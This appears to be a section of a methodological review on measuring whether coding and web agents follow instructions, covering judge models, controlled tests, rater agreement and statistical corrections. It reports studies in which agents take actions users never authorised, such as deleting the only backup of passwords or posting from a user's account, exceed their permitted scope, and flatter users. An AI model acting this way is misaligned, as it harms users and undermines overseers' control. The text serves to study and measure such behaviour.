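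The extra check may be good practice, since a tool can fail without reporting an error. But a compliance rate that counts that check partly measures whether the agent works the way the judge would. Rubrics can create the same problem by design. Wang and colleagues include "insufficient testing" among their 24 features, and *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* adds rubrics based on good coding habits. These are reasonable measures of quality, but they belong in a compliance rate only if the user or the project asked for the behaviour.

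A simple safeguard is to require the judge to quote, for each deviation, both the instruction and the action that broke it. In the invented session, a judge might flag the agent for not writing a new test for the date bug. The transcript contains no instruction to write one, so the deviation would not count.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Changing a judge's prompt can change its verdicts on the same transcripts. Mohammadi gave one model every step of the support runs but asked it only whether the final reply was right. On errors that left the reply unchanged, the model's paired discrimination was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was instructed to check each step. A researcher who rewrites a judge's prompt between two releases of an agent may therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the agent.

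Replacing the judge model can have a much larger effect. When checking each step, Mohammadi's main judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, flagged none of the 100 correct runs, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the same task flagged all 100. The Llama model also flagged 99% of the faulty runs, so testing on those alone would have hidden the failure. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger judges may not differ this much.

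Updating the software that runs the model can also change a judge's results. Before one update, the judge that read only the replies flagged between 34% and 76% of the errors that left the reply unchanged. Afterward, with the same prompt, it flagged between 20% and 26%. It could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones before or after the update.

Nepal and colleagues had two models label the whole collection so that the results would depend less on one model. The models agreed well on the ten labels for which both had passed the initial test. When a measurement continues for months, researchers can keep a fixed set of transcripts and run both the old and new judges on it before switching. If the new judge finds twice as many deviations in that set, a similar jump in the next month's figures may reflect the new judge rather than a worse agent.

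## Controlled tests of whether the instruction made a difference

Suppose a user tells an agent to add type hints (notes stating what kinds of values a function takes and returns) to its Python code, and every function the agent writes has them. A scorer would rightly record compliance. But the agent may add type hints even when nobody asks, in which case the instruction changed nothing. We can't tell from the transcript, because it covers only a session in which the user gave the instruction.

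Whether an instruction caused the agent's behavior matters to a developer deciding whether to keep a line in a context file, and to anyone predicting how the agent will treat an instruction that goes against its habits. It may not matter to a user who just wants type hints. Voria and colleagues found an average compliance of 59.8% in real commits, but they had no matching commits made without the instructions, so the figure doesn't show whether the instructions made a difference. Ding and colleagues, like AgentPex, separate following rules from solving the task, but both still count it as a pass when the agent's behavior matches a rule by coincidence.

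### Running the task without the instruction

Researchers can test whether an instruction made a difference by running the same task with and without it, keeping the model, software and project files the same. Suppose the agent's behaviour matches a rule in 90% of runs with the rule and 80% without it. The runs fall into four groups, according to whether the agent's behaviour would match the rule in each condition.

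| | Matches with the rule | Breaks it with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches without the rule** | Unaffected (*u*) | Made worse (*w*) |
| **Breaks it without the rule** | Improved (*i*) | Never matches (*n*) |

The two measured rates give *u* + *i* = 90% and *u* + *w* = 80%, so *i* − *w* = 10%. If the rule never makes an agent worse, *w* is zero and *i* is 10%. In that case, the rule changed half of the 20% of runs that would have broken it, and it made the difference in only one in nine of the runs that matched it. If the rule made 5% of runs worse, it must have improved 15%, which is three-quarters of the runs that would have broken it.

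Agents behave differently from run to run, so the comparison also needs many runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference would be about 0 to 20 points, and with 400 it would be about 5 to 15.

Rules can make agents perform worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents small programming tasks with no rules file, a one-page rules file, or a neutral file of the same length. The rules told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request such as a duplicate payment. With the rules, Codex added keys that the tasks hadn't asked for and passed 67.7% of the hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without a file. It passed every test with the neutral file, so the content of the rules probably caused the drop.

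Dhuri also checked the agents' code for certain kinds of bugs and found none in any of the three conditions. A scorer who saw only the runs with the rules file might have credited the rules for the absence of those bugs, even though the runs without the rules had none either.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents followed the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Agents worked on the same issues in two conditions. In the first, the rule stayed where the project kept it. In the second, the researchers quoted the rule in a file that agents load automatically. Agents in the first condition opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of runs, so that condition is close to a run without the instruction, although a project's pull request template could still hint at the rule.

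| Model | Ran required checks: rule left in project | Ran required checks: rule quoted | Disclosed AI help: rule left in project | Disclosed AI help: rule quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 40% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 37% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 17% | 60% |

Quoting the rule about checks made no difference to GPT-5.5, so its 92% doesn't show that it was following the rule. It did disclose AI help more often with the quotation. If the quotation never stopped it from disclosing, then it led GPT-5.5 to disclose in about three-fifths of the runs where it would otherwise have said nothing about AI help. Each percentage comes from 25 to 30 runs, so small changes such as DeepSeek's are probably noise.

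GPT-5.3-Codex rarely ran the checks even when the rule was quoted, although it was able to run them. When Yang and colleagues told it after a run which rule it had broken, it ran the checks in all 27 cases.

Stating a limit can make an agent much less likely to overstep it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that differed only in a passage setting out what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code exceeded the permitted scope in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes the only backup of a live system's passwords. However, Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a scripted reckless agent caused more violations than a scripted cautious one, so the passage would probably matter less in everyday tasks with fewer ways to overstep.

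Comparisons are much weaker when something else changes along with the instruction. In the career-reflection studies by Nepal and colleagues, the agent praised or reassured people in 84% of turns when the instruction mildly cautioned against it, and in 52% when the wording was firmer. The firmer wording may have helped, but the two studies also had different participants.

### Rules that go against an agent's habits

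*Harness-IF* uses runs without the instruction to identify rules that agents tend to break when they haven't been given it. The benchmark has 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages. Its rules appear in system prompts, project files, user messages, and descriptions of tools and skills (reusable guides to particular kinds of work). Twelve models attempted every task three times, and each run received a separate verdict on every applicable rule.

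To find the agents' defaults, the researchers ran nine models on the tasks without the rule. If at least five went against it, the researchers labelled the rule as contrary to the default. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Model | All rules | Rules opposed to defaults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
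| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |

The twelve models' accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules and from 66.1% to 78.6% on rules opposed to defaults. Every model did worse on the latter, by 5.81 points on average. That understates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because rules opposed to defaults supply 52% of the verdicts in the score for all rules. The models must have scored about 12 points higher on average on the remaining rules than on those opposed to defaults.

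Neither figure measures how much compliance was coincidental. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder to follow for other reasons. The label requires only five of the nine models to break a rule when they aren't given it, so up to four may have satisfied it anyway, and some passes on these rules could be coincidences. A direct measure would compare each model's pass rate on each rule when the model is given the rule and when it isn't.

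Only 44.1% of the verdicts on rules opposed to defaults rely on labels from the withholding test. Another 46.5% rely on the researchers' earlier judgments, and the origin of the remaining labels is unknown. When the researchers used only labels they could recover from the test, the average gap grew to 11.8 points.

About 87% of the verdicts also relied at least partly on a language model, and many verdicts changed when a different one was used. On rules that programs alone could check, every tested model still did worse when the rule opposed its default behavior, by 13.1 points on average, so the evidence for the direction of the gap is stronger than the evidence for its size.

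Comparing compliance rates can be badly misleading if the comparison ignores what agents do by default. Agents followed 79.1% of rules in project files but only 54.5% of those in user messages. This gap doesn't show that agents pay less attention to users, because every scored rule in a user message went against the default, while only some of those in project files did.

### Swapping conflicting instructions

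A pilot in *Harness-IF* tested which instruction source an agent follows when two sources conflict. In an invented example, the system prompt specifies tabs and the project file specifies spaces. An agent that uses spaces may be following the project file, or it may use spaces by default.

The researchers dealt with this by swapping the rules between the two sources in half of the runs. An agent that always used spaces would then match each source's rule equally often, so its habit would cancel out. The pilot used four pairs of conflicting style rules and nine older models, and 889 of its 916 runs clearly showed which source the agent followed.

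When instructions conflicted, system prompts, project files and user messages tied for the highest priority, ahead of tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. The user's message came last in the input but only tied, which is evidence against agents simply obeying whatever comes last. Only six of the nine models showed the full pattern individually. The test used four pairs of style rules, so it can't establish how agents would handle a conflict over deleting data.

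### Actions beyond the user's authority

Users often leave limits unstated and expect an agent to infer them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), led from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, tested whether agents infer these limits. The researchers built 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, travel and software. Forty-four came directly from documented cases of agents overstepping, and the other 242 varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

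An "authorization contract" defines each task. It contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and one or more specific actions the user did not authorise. The agent receives the instruction but not the list of unauthorised actions. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post a reply from the user's account.

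The agent could finish each task without taking the unauthorised action, but nothing in the test environment blocked that action. Each task put some pressure on the agent, such as a tedious approved procedure when a shortcut was available, or text planted by an attacker. A language model played the user, answering only when the agent contacted it and refusing any unauthorised action the agent proposed.

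The researchers recorded messages, tool calls and events on the simulated services, and compared files before and after each run. Claude Opus 5.5 then checked this evidence for the listed actions. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts, and their labels matched on 97. In one of the disagreements, a user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier, which the person considered unauthorised and the model treated as context.

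Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, produced 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them.

| Condition | Rate | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest combination (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% | Highest combination (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | Planted malicious text | 17.6% |
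| Action causes direct harm | 17.9% | No direct harm | 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent did not ask | 21.6% |

The rows on pressure and harm compare matched pairs of tasks. The difference for harm was not statistically significant. The software around the model also mattered, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's program and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

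Asking the user may help agents stay within their authority, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because agents chose when to ask. The agent contacted the user in 313 of the runs with an unauthorised action, but in 214 of those it did so only after overstepping.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and program. At least one of the three runs contained an unauthorised action in 24.3% of cases. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, that figure would be about 47%. Violations therefore seem to recur on the same tasks, and an agent that stays within its authority on a task once will often do so again.

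The 19.2% can include actions the user never explicitly prohibited, so it isn't a rate of broken instructions as defined in earlier sections. In the forum example, the user never said not to post, so a scorer who counts only stated instructions might find no deviation. The study also doesn't count unauthorised actions missing from the task's list, such as a deletion nobody anticipated. Every run includes the user's instruction, so we can't tell from the overall rate how much the instruction restrained the agent.

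### Test rates and real sessions

Controlled tests avoid several problems that make transcripts hard to score. Researchers write the instructions, so nobody has to extract them from a conversation or guess whether the user withdrew them. The log can include every tool call and file change. Researchers can also repeat a task, which matters because results vary between attempts. In *Harness-IF*, a model's accuracy on the same task varied by an average of 15.6 points across its three attempts, more than the 13.7-point overall gap between the best and worst models.

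These advantages depend on simplifying the user. The simulated user in the authorization study had a fixed intention and never extended the agent's permission. Real users make vague requests, change their minds and approve things they haven't read closely. Each run also had a limit of five minutes and 35 agent turns, so the study can't show whether an agent forgets an instruction after several hours.

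Researchers also choose tasks that are likely to reveal failures, which can push the measured failure rate well above the rate in real use. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around known ways of overstepping, and *Harness-IF* selected tasks partly by how well they distinguished between models. Suppose an agent oversteps in 19% of sessions that contain a temptation to do so and in 1% of other sessions. If 5% of real sessions contain one, its overall rate would be about 1.9%, a tenth of the rate on a benchmark made only of tempting tasks.

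The difference could also go the other way, because a long session gives an agent more chances to break an instruction than a five-minute task does. The rates also have different denominators, which are runs in the authorization study, rules in *Harness-IF*, and exchanges in SWE-chat's pushback rate. Converting a test rate into a field rate would require knowing how often each kind of situation arises in real use and how agents behave in each.

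Researchers could bring the two kinds of evidence closer together by replaying real requests. They would restore a project to its state at the start of a session and run the agent on the user's first message, with and without a particular line in the context file. Later messages are harder to replay because the user wrote them in response to the agent's original actions.

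## Checking classifiers against human raters

A measured compliance rate is only as good as the classifier behind it. The standard procedure for checking a classifier against human labels has six steps:

1. Write a codebook that defines each label.
2. Draw a sample of transcripts, including some that the classifier did not flag.
3. Have two people label the sample independently.
4. Measure how often they agree.
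5. Have them discuss and settle their disagreements.
6. Score the classifier on transcripts that nobody used to tune it.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook gives raters a definition of each label, some examples, and rules for doubtful cases. An invented entry for "deviation" might read:

> The log shows an action that an instruction in force forbade, or the log is complete and lacks an action that an instruction required. A forbidden action counts even if it failed. Quote the instruction and cite the tool call. If missing parts of the log could change the answer, choose "unclear".

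Raters usually find the gaps in a codebook by trying to use it. Tang and colleagues developed theirs in three rounds. Two researchers independently devised categories for 100 records and merged them into a first version. A language model then labelled the full set using it, and the researchers read ten records from each subcategory to find definitions that needed splitting, merging or rewording. In the second round, they changed four subcategories. In the third, they merged one that covered only 0.11% of records and then found nothing more to change.

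For each of their main labelling tasks, Baumann and colleagues had two annotators discuss ten examples until they agreed on every label. The annotators then labelled another 90 independently and resolved their disagreements, which produced 100 human labels per task. For labels describing whole repositories, the second annotator instead reviewed the first one's choices and accepted or changed them. This is quicker, but people may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so the agreement is weaker evidence. Showing raters the classifier's label creates the same problem.

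### Sampling exchanges that the classifier did not flag

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 exchanges. Raters read 200 of the flagged exchanges and confirm a deviation in 160, so precision is 80% and about 400 of the 500 flags are right. This sample can't show how many deviations the judge missed, because all of those are among the 9,500 exchanges it didn't flag.

The raters therefore also read 200 unflagged exchanges and find deviations in four (2%). That implies about 190 missed deviations across the collection and a recall of 68% (400 of 590). Pooling the two samples without weighting them would give a recall of 98% (160 of 164), because flagged exchanges make up half of what the raters read but only 5% of the collection.

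Even the weighted estimate is rough. Four deviations in 200 unflagged exchanges give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5.0% for the deviation rate, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 84%. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by reading more of the exchanges that are likely to contain a missed deviation, such as those followed by pushback. They still have to sample the remaining exchanges and weight each group by its size.

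The final test set should also come from different projects than the tuning transcripts. Exchanges from one project share a context file and often a user, so a classifier tuned on some of them will probably do better on the rest than on exchanges from other projects.

### Cohen's kappa

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each rater had used the labels equally often but assigned them at random:

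kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

As an invented example, two raters label 100 exchanges.

| | Rater B: compliance | Rater B: deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: compliance | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: deviation | 4 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 92 of 100 exchanges. Each chose "compliance" 94 times and "deviation" six times, so by chance they would agree at a rate of 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 88.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which looks poor next to 92% because perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

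If the raters had still disagreed on eight exchanges but agreed on 46 cases of compliance and 46 deviations, expected agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.84.

### Whether to report kappa for rare labels

A strong imbalance between labels can lower kappa even when annotators agree most of the time. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in a 1990 paper, *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. Tang and colleagues cite it as their reason for reporting percentage agreement instead of kappa.

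However, the low kappa in the example reflects a real problem for anyone who wants to count deviations. Both raters saw a deviation in only two of the ten exchanges where at least one did. The 92% agreement hides this, just as overall agreement would have hidden the failure of the keyword list in Amyot's project.

Reporting agreement separately for each label avoids much of the dispute. Agreement on a label is twice the number of exchanges where both raters chose it, divided by the total number of times the two raters chose it. In the example, it is 96% for compliance (180 of 188) and 33% for deviation (4 of 12). Publishing the full table of counts is even better, because readers can calculate any measure they prefer.

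The choice between percent agreement and kappa matters for some of Tang and colleagues' results. Their annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a resolution was visible, but about 91% of episodes in the full set had no visible resolution. If both annotators marked about 91% of episodes "unknown", chance agreement would be about 83% and kappa about 0.53.

### Agreement in Tang and colleagues' study

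Tang and colleagues had two researchers label a random sample of 100 episodes and then agree on a final label for each. They compared these final labels with those from the language model that labelled the full set.

| What the label describes | The two humans agreed | The model matched the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problem | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity of damage | 71% | 64% |
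| Where the damage occurred | 76% | 86% |
| Whether a resolution is visible | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved the problem | 85% | 88% |

(The rows on where the damage occurred and who resolved the problem use separate samples of 29 and 34 episodes, because they apply only to some episodes.)

The model's score is higher than the agreement between the two researchers in five of the six rows, but this doesn't show that the model is a better rater, because the researchers were compared with each other and the model was compared with labels they had settled together. If at least one of them had originally chosen each final label, the average researcher would have matched the final label for the cause in 82.5% of cases, compared with 72% for the model.

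The severity result casts doubt on one of the study's main findings, that 90.50% of episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust for the developer. The model matched the final severity label in 64 of 100 episodes. If it chose "effort or trust" for about 90 of them, in line with its rate in the full set, the humans could have chosen that label for at most about 74, which is the 64 matches plus the ten or so episodes to which the model gave another label. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy, this upper limit would be about 82%. The 90.50% is therefore probably too high, although the accuracy alone doesn't show whether the humans saw more damage or found the severity harder to determine.

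The study's precision check is more reassuring. The annotators disagreed on only six of the 200 records they checked, and precision was 93% (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%).

The average completeness rating of 1.77 out of 2 for 30 sessions (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 1.93) is harder to interpret. Dividing it by 2 does not give a recall of 88%, because a rating of 1 could mean that the procedure missed one episode of two or one of ten. Any sessions without complaints would also be rated 2 if the procedure found nothing in them.

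The rejected records allow a rough estimate of the second pass's recall. After loosening the second-pass prompt, Tang and colleagues read 30 extra records, of which three were genuine. If a tenth of all 13,778 rejected records were genuine, the second pass would have discarded about 1,400 real episodes and kept about 15,000, a recall of 92%. The true recall is probably higher, because the 30 records were borderline cases. This estimate doesn't cover episodes that the first pass missed.

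### Agreement and accuracy in SWE-chat

Human annotators agreed well on pushback in SWE-chat, but the classifier matched their labels less often.

| | Four categories | Pushback or not |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two annotators | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 matched the final label | 74% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-9B matched the final label | 67% | 79% |

Kappa is high here partly because the labels were balanced. Going by the published figures, the annotators classed about half the messages as pushback, so the agreement expected by chance was only about 50%.

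Baumann and colleagues used the cheaper Qwen3.5-9B to label the full collection. Because 21% of its labels were wrong, the reported pushback rate was 45.7%, but the true rate could be as low as 25% if every error was a false alarm, or as high as 67% if every error was a missed case. They published counts for each kind of error, which narrow the range. The two kinds partly cancel out, so the overall rate may be close to the true one even though many individual labels are wrong.

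The 79% may be slightly too high. Baumann and colleagues tried several models and two to four prompt wordings for each task, then used the same 100 human labels both to choose among them and to report accuracy. Suppose four prompts were each 75% accurate in the long run and made independent errors. On a sample of 100, the best of the four would score about 79% on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same messages, which reduces the effect, but measuring accuracy on a new set of labels would remove it.

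Session ratings were less consistent than pushback labels. The two annotators ranked sessions in a similar order of success (correlation 0.76), but agreed less on the actual scores out of 100 (intraclass correlation 0.50, where 1 would mean identical scores). Such ratings are better for finding unsuccessful sessions than for measuring exactly how successful agents are.

### Judges of web agents compared with experts

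*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested automatic judges on agents that use websites. Six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts at tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating business records. They recorded whether the agent had succeeded, taken unnecessary actions with possible side effects, or repeated itself without making progress. A second expert relabelled one agent's attempts on one set of tasks and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases.

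None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70% precision, the share of attempts labelled successful that experts also considered successful. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The original benchmarks' task-specific rules had higher precision, at 83.8%, but only 55.9% recall. For example, a rule that required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" rejected a full sentence containing it.

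Some of the judges' errors involved instructions. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the cereal but never bought it, yet the judge stated that it had. Judges had even more trouble with side effects. In tests of a GPT-4o mini judge with four kinds of input, no more than 7.2% of its flags for side effects were right.

These errors can also change which agent looks better.

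| Success rate on WebArena tasks | GPT-4o agent | Qwen2.5-VL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o judge | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| Task-specific rules | 25.6% | 29.5% |

The experts found the GPT-4o agent nine points more successful than the Qwen agent, but both automatic methods ranked it lower. The judge overestimated the GPT-4o agent's success by about eight points and the Qwen agent's by about 19.

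All of these judges used models from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models judge. Later studies, including *Gaming the Judge* and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, still found related problems.

### Correcting a measured rate

Researchers can correct a classifier's overall result for its errors if they know its sensitivity, also called recall, and its specificity, the share of compliant exchanges it leaves unflagged.

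The classifier flags true deviations at a rate equal to its sensitivity and compliant exchanges at a rate equal to 1 − specificity. The share that it flags overall is therefore

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

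The formula gives the correct deviation rate in the example from the first section, where a classifier flagged 10 of 100 instructions and raters found 20 deviations. The classifier's sensitivity was 0.40 (8 of 20) and its specificity was 0.975 (78 of 80), so the corrected rate is 0.075 / 0.375, or 20%.

Correcting the flagged rate for a judge's errors matters most when deviations are rare. Suppose a hypothetical judge catches 80% of deviations (a sensitivity of 0.80), wrongly flags 1% of compliant exchanges (a specificity of 0.99), and flags 1.8% of exchanges overall. The corrected deviation rate is (0.018 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.0%. In 10,000 exchanges, there would be about 101 deviations, of which the judge would flag 81. It would also flag 99 of the 9,899 compliant exchanges, so more than half of its 180 flags would be false.

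Small changes in specificity then have large effects on the result.

| Specificity | Corrected rate if 1.8% are flagged and sensitivity is 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | 2.3% |
| 0.995 | 1.6% |
| 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 0.985 | 0.4% |
| 0.982 | 0% |

Transluce's judge also flagged 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, for severe overselling, but without published error rates for that judge readers can't correct the figure.

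The correction makes much less difference when the two labels are about equally common. If Qwen3.5-9B had 79% sensitivity and 79% specificity for pushback in SWE-chat, the corrected pushback rate would be about 43% instead of 45.7%.

A researcher could also estimate the true rate by multiplying the flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall. This works on the collection where they measured precision, but precision depends on how common deviations are. The judge in the invented example would have a precision of 45% when 1% of exchanges contain deviations and 95% when 20% do. Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the rate changes, so they are safer to use on new data.

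### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The corrected rate is less certain than the number of transcripts might suggest, because researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a much smaller set of human labels. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes all three sources of error:

variance = [ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

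Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* exchanges, *r* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. The human-labelled set contains *m*₀ compliant exchanges and *m*₁ deviations.

Suppose the invented judge labelled 10,000 exchanges, and its error rates were estimated from 500 compliant exchanges and 100 deviations labelled by humans. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from 0 to about 2.2%. About 91% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so having the judge label a million more exchanges would barely narrow the interval. Increasing the number of compliant exchanges in the human-labelled set to 5,000 would narrow it to roughly 0.5% to 1.5%.

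Lee and colleagues tested a version of the correction with small-sample adjustments in a simulation with 1,000 judged cases and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, the corrected intervals were also reliable but had average widths of 18 to 27 percentage points.

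With intervals that wide, it may be better to calculate the rate directly from the human labels. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the estimate from human labels alone. According to their formula, if a judge had equal sensitivity and specificity and could label unlimited data, both would have to exceed about 85% when half of the cases are deviations, 93% when a tenth are, and 99% when one in a hundred is.

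Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, combines the human rate with the judge's labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a later version of the method, PPI++, as

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose raters find deviations in 10% of a random sample of 500 exchanges. The judge flags 14% of the same sample but only 12% of the full collection, which suggests that the sample has a higher rate of deviations than the full collection. The estimate is 8% with λ at 1, 9% with λ at 0.5, and the raters' 10% with λ at 0. PPI++ sets λ to reduce the variance of the estimate, so a judge whose labels poorly predict the human labels has little effect on it.

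Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labelled sample that represents the full collection. Lee and colleagues show that if researchers deliberately add deviations to the sample to have enough to study, the estimate becomes biased unless they account for the addition. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a sample, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample as in the full collection. They may differ if the added deviations are unusually obvious.

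### Using one set of error rates for two agents

A judge's error rates can differ between agents, so correcting every agent's results with rates measured on one of them can mislead. Suppose two agents both deviate in 10% of exchanges, and the judge detects 80% of deviations by either. It wrongly flags 5% of agent A's compliant exchanges but 10% of agent B's, because B's logs are harder to follow. In total, it flags 12.5% of A's exchanges and 17% of B's. If a researcher corrects both results using the error rates measured on A, the estimated deviation rates are 10% for A and 16% for B. The correction increases the apparent gap from 4.5 to 6 percentage points, even though the agents deviate equally often.

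Fiedler shows that this kind of bias grows as the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets smaller. This denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags compliant and deviant exchanges at the same rate. At a *J* of 0.2, the correction multiplies a mismatch in the flagged rate by five.

Fiedler used two judges to grade Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. One comparison that used shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates were more similar for the two models, and the estimates were better.

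Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before comparing them. This matters for agents too, since the same judge overestimated one agent's success much more than the other's in the WebArena results. A new release of an agent can cause the same problem if it writes longer reports or uses different tools.

### When human labels are weak

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but raters usually see less than the user did. They may not have the project's files, the full tool log or any knowledge of what the user meant. Shin's volunteers, for example, had to judge compliance from text alone. Two raters missing the same information can agree on a wrong answer.

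Even a low rate of rater error can badly distort a classifier's score when deviations are rare. Suppose 1,000 exchanges contain 20 deviations and a classifier flags exactly those 20. Raters also find all 20 but mislabel 2% of the compliant exchanges, which adds about 20 false deviations. Measured against the raters' labels, the classifier's recall would be about 50% instead of 100%.

Giving raters better material helps. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts could open the website and inspect the structure of its pages when screenshots were not enough. For coding agents, raters could receive copies of the project from before and after the exchange, along with the complete tool log. They could then check whether the agent edited anything in a forbidden folder, but they might still have to guess whether the user's "keep it simple" ruled out adding a new software library. In such cases, an "unclear"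 label reflects the uncertainty better than a majority vote.

Tang and colleagues found that human annotators agreed on the cause of a problem in 65% of cases, and that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other in 60%. They conclude that the judgment itself is difficult. Better prompts may therefore not help a classifier with questions on which people disagree.

### Comparing labels with telemetry

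Researchers can check some labels without human raters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and assign each session to one of nine types of work, such as building something new or planning a change. Anthropic then compared these labels with telemetry, the data its software records automatically, which includes whether a session added or deleted lines of code. The telemetry recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

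This resembles a check of precision. It doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received another label, and a session can change code while its main purpose is something else. Telemetry also can't confirm finer distinctions, such as whether the user was building a feature or fixing a bug. But the check can cover every session without anyone reading private conversations.

Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger reference model, which agreed with them on most sessions. This is weaker evidence than agreement with human raters, because two language models may misread a session in the same way. The company notes that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

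A compliance study could use telemetry in a similar way. If a judge concludes that the agent ran the full test suite before committing, the log should contain a full test run followed by a commit. Frequent mismatches between verdicts and log entries would reveal a problem with the judge or the log. A high match rate would support the judge's verdicts on that instruction, but not on whether the agent kept its changes simple or correctly understood which files the user wanted left alone.
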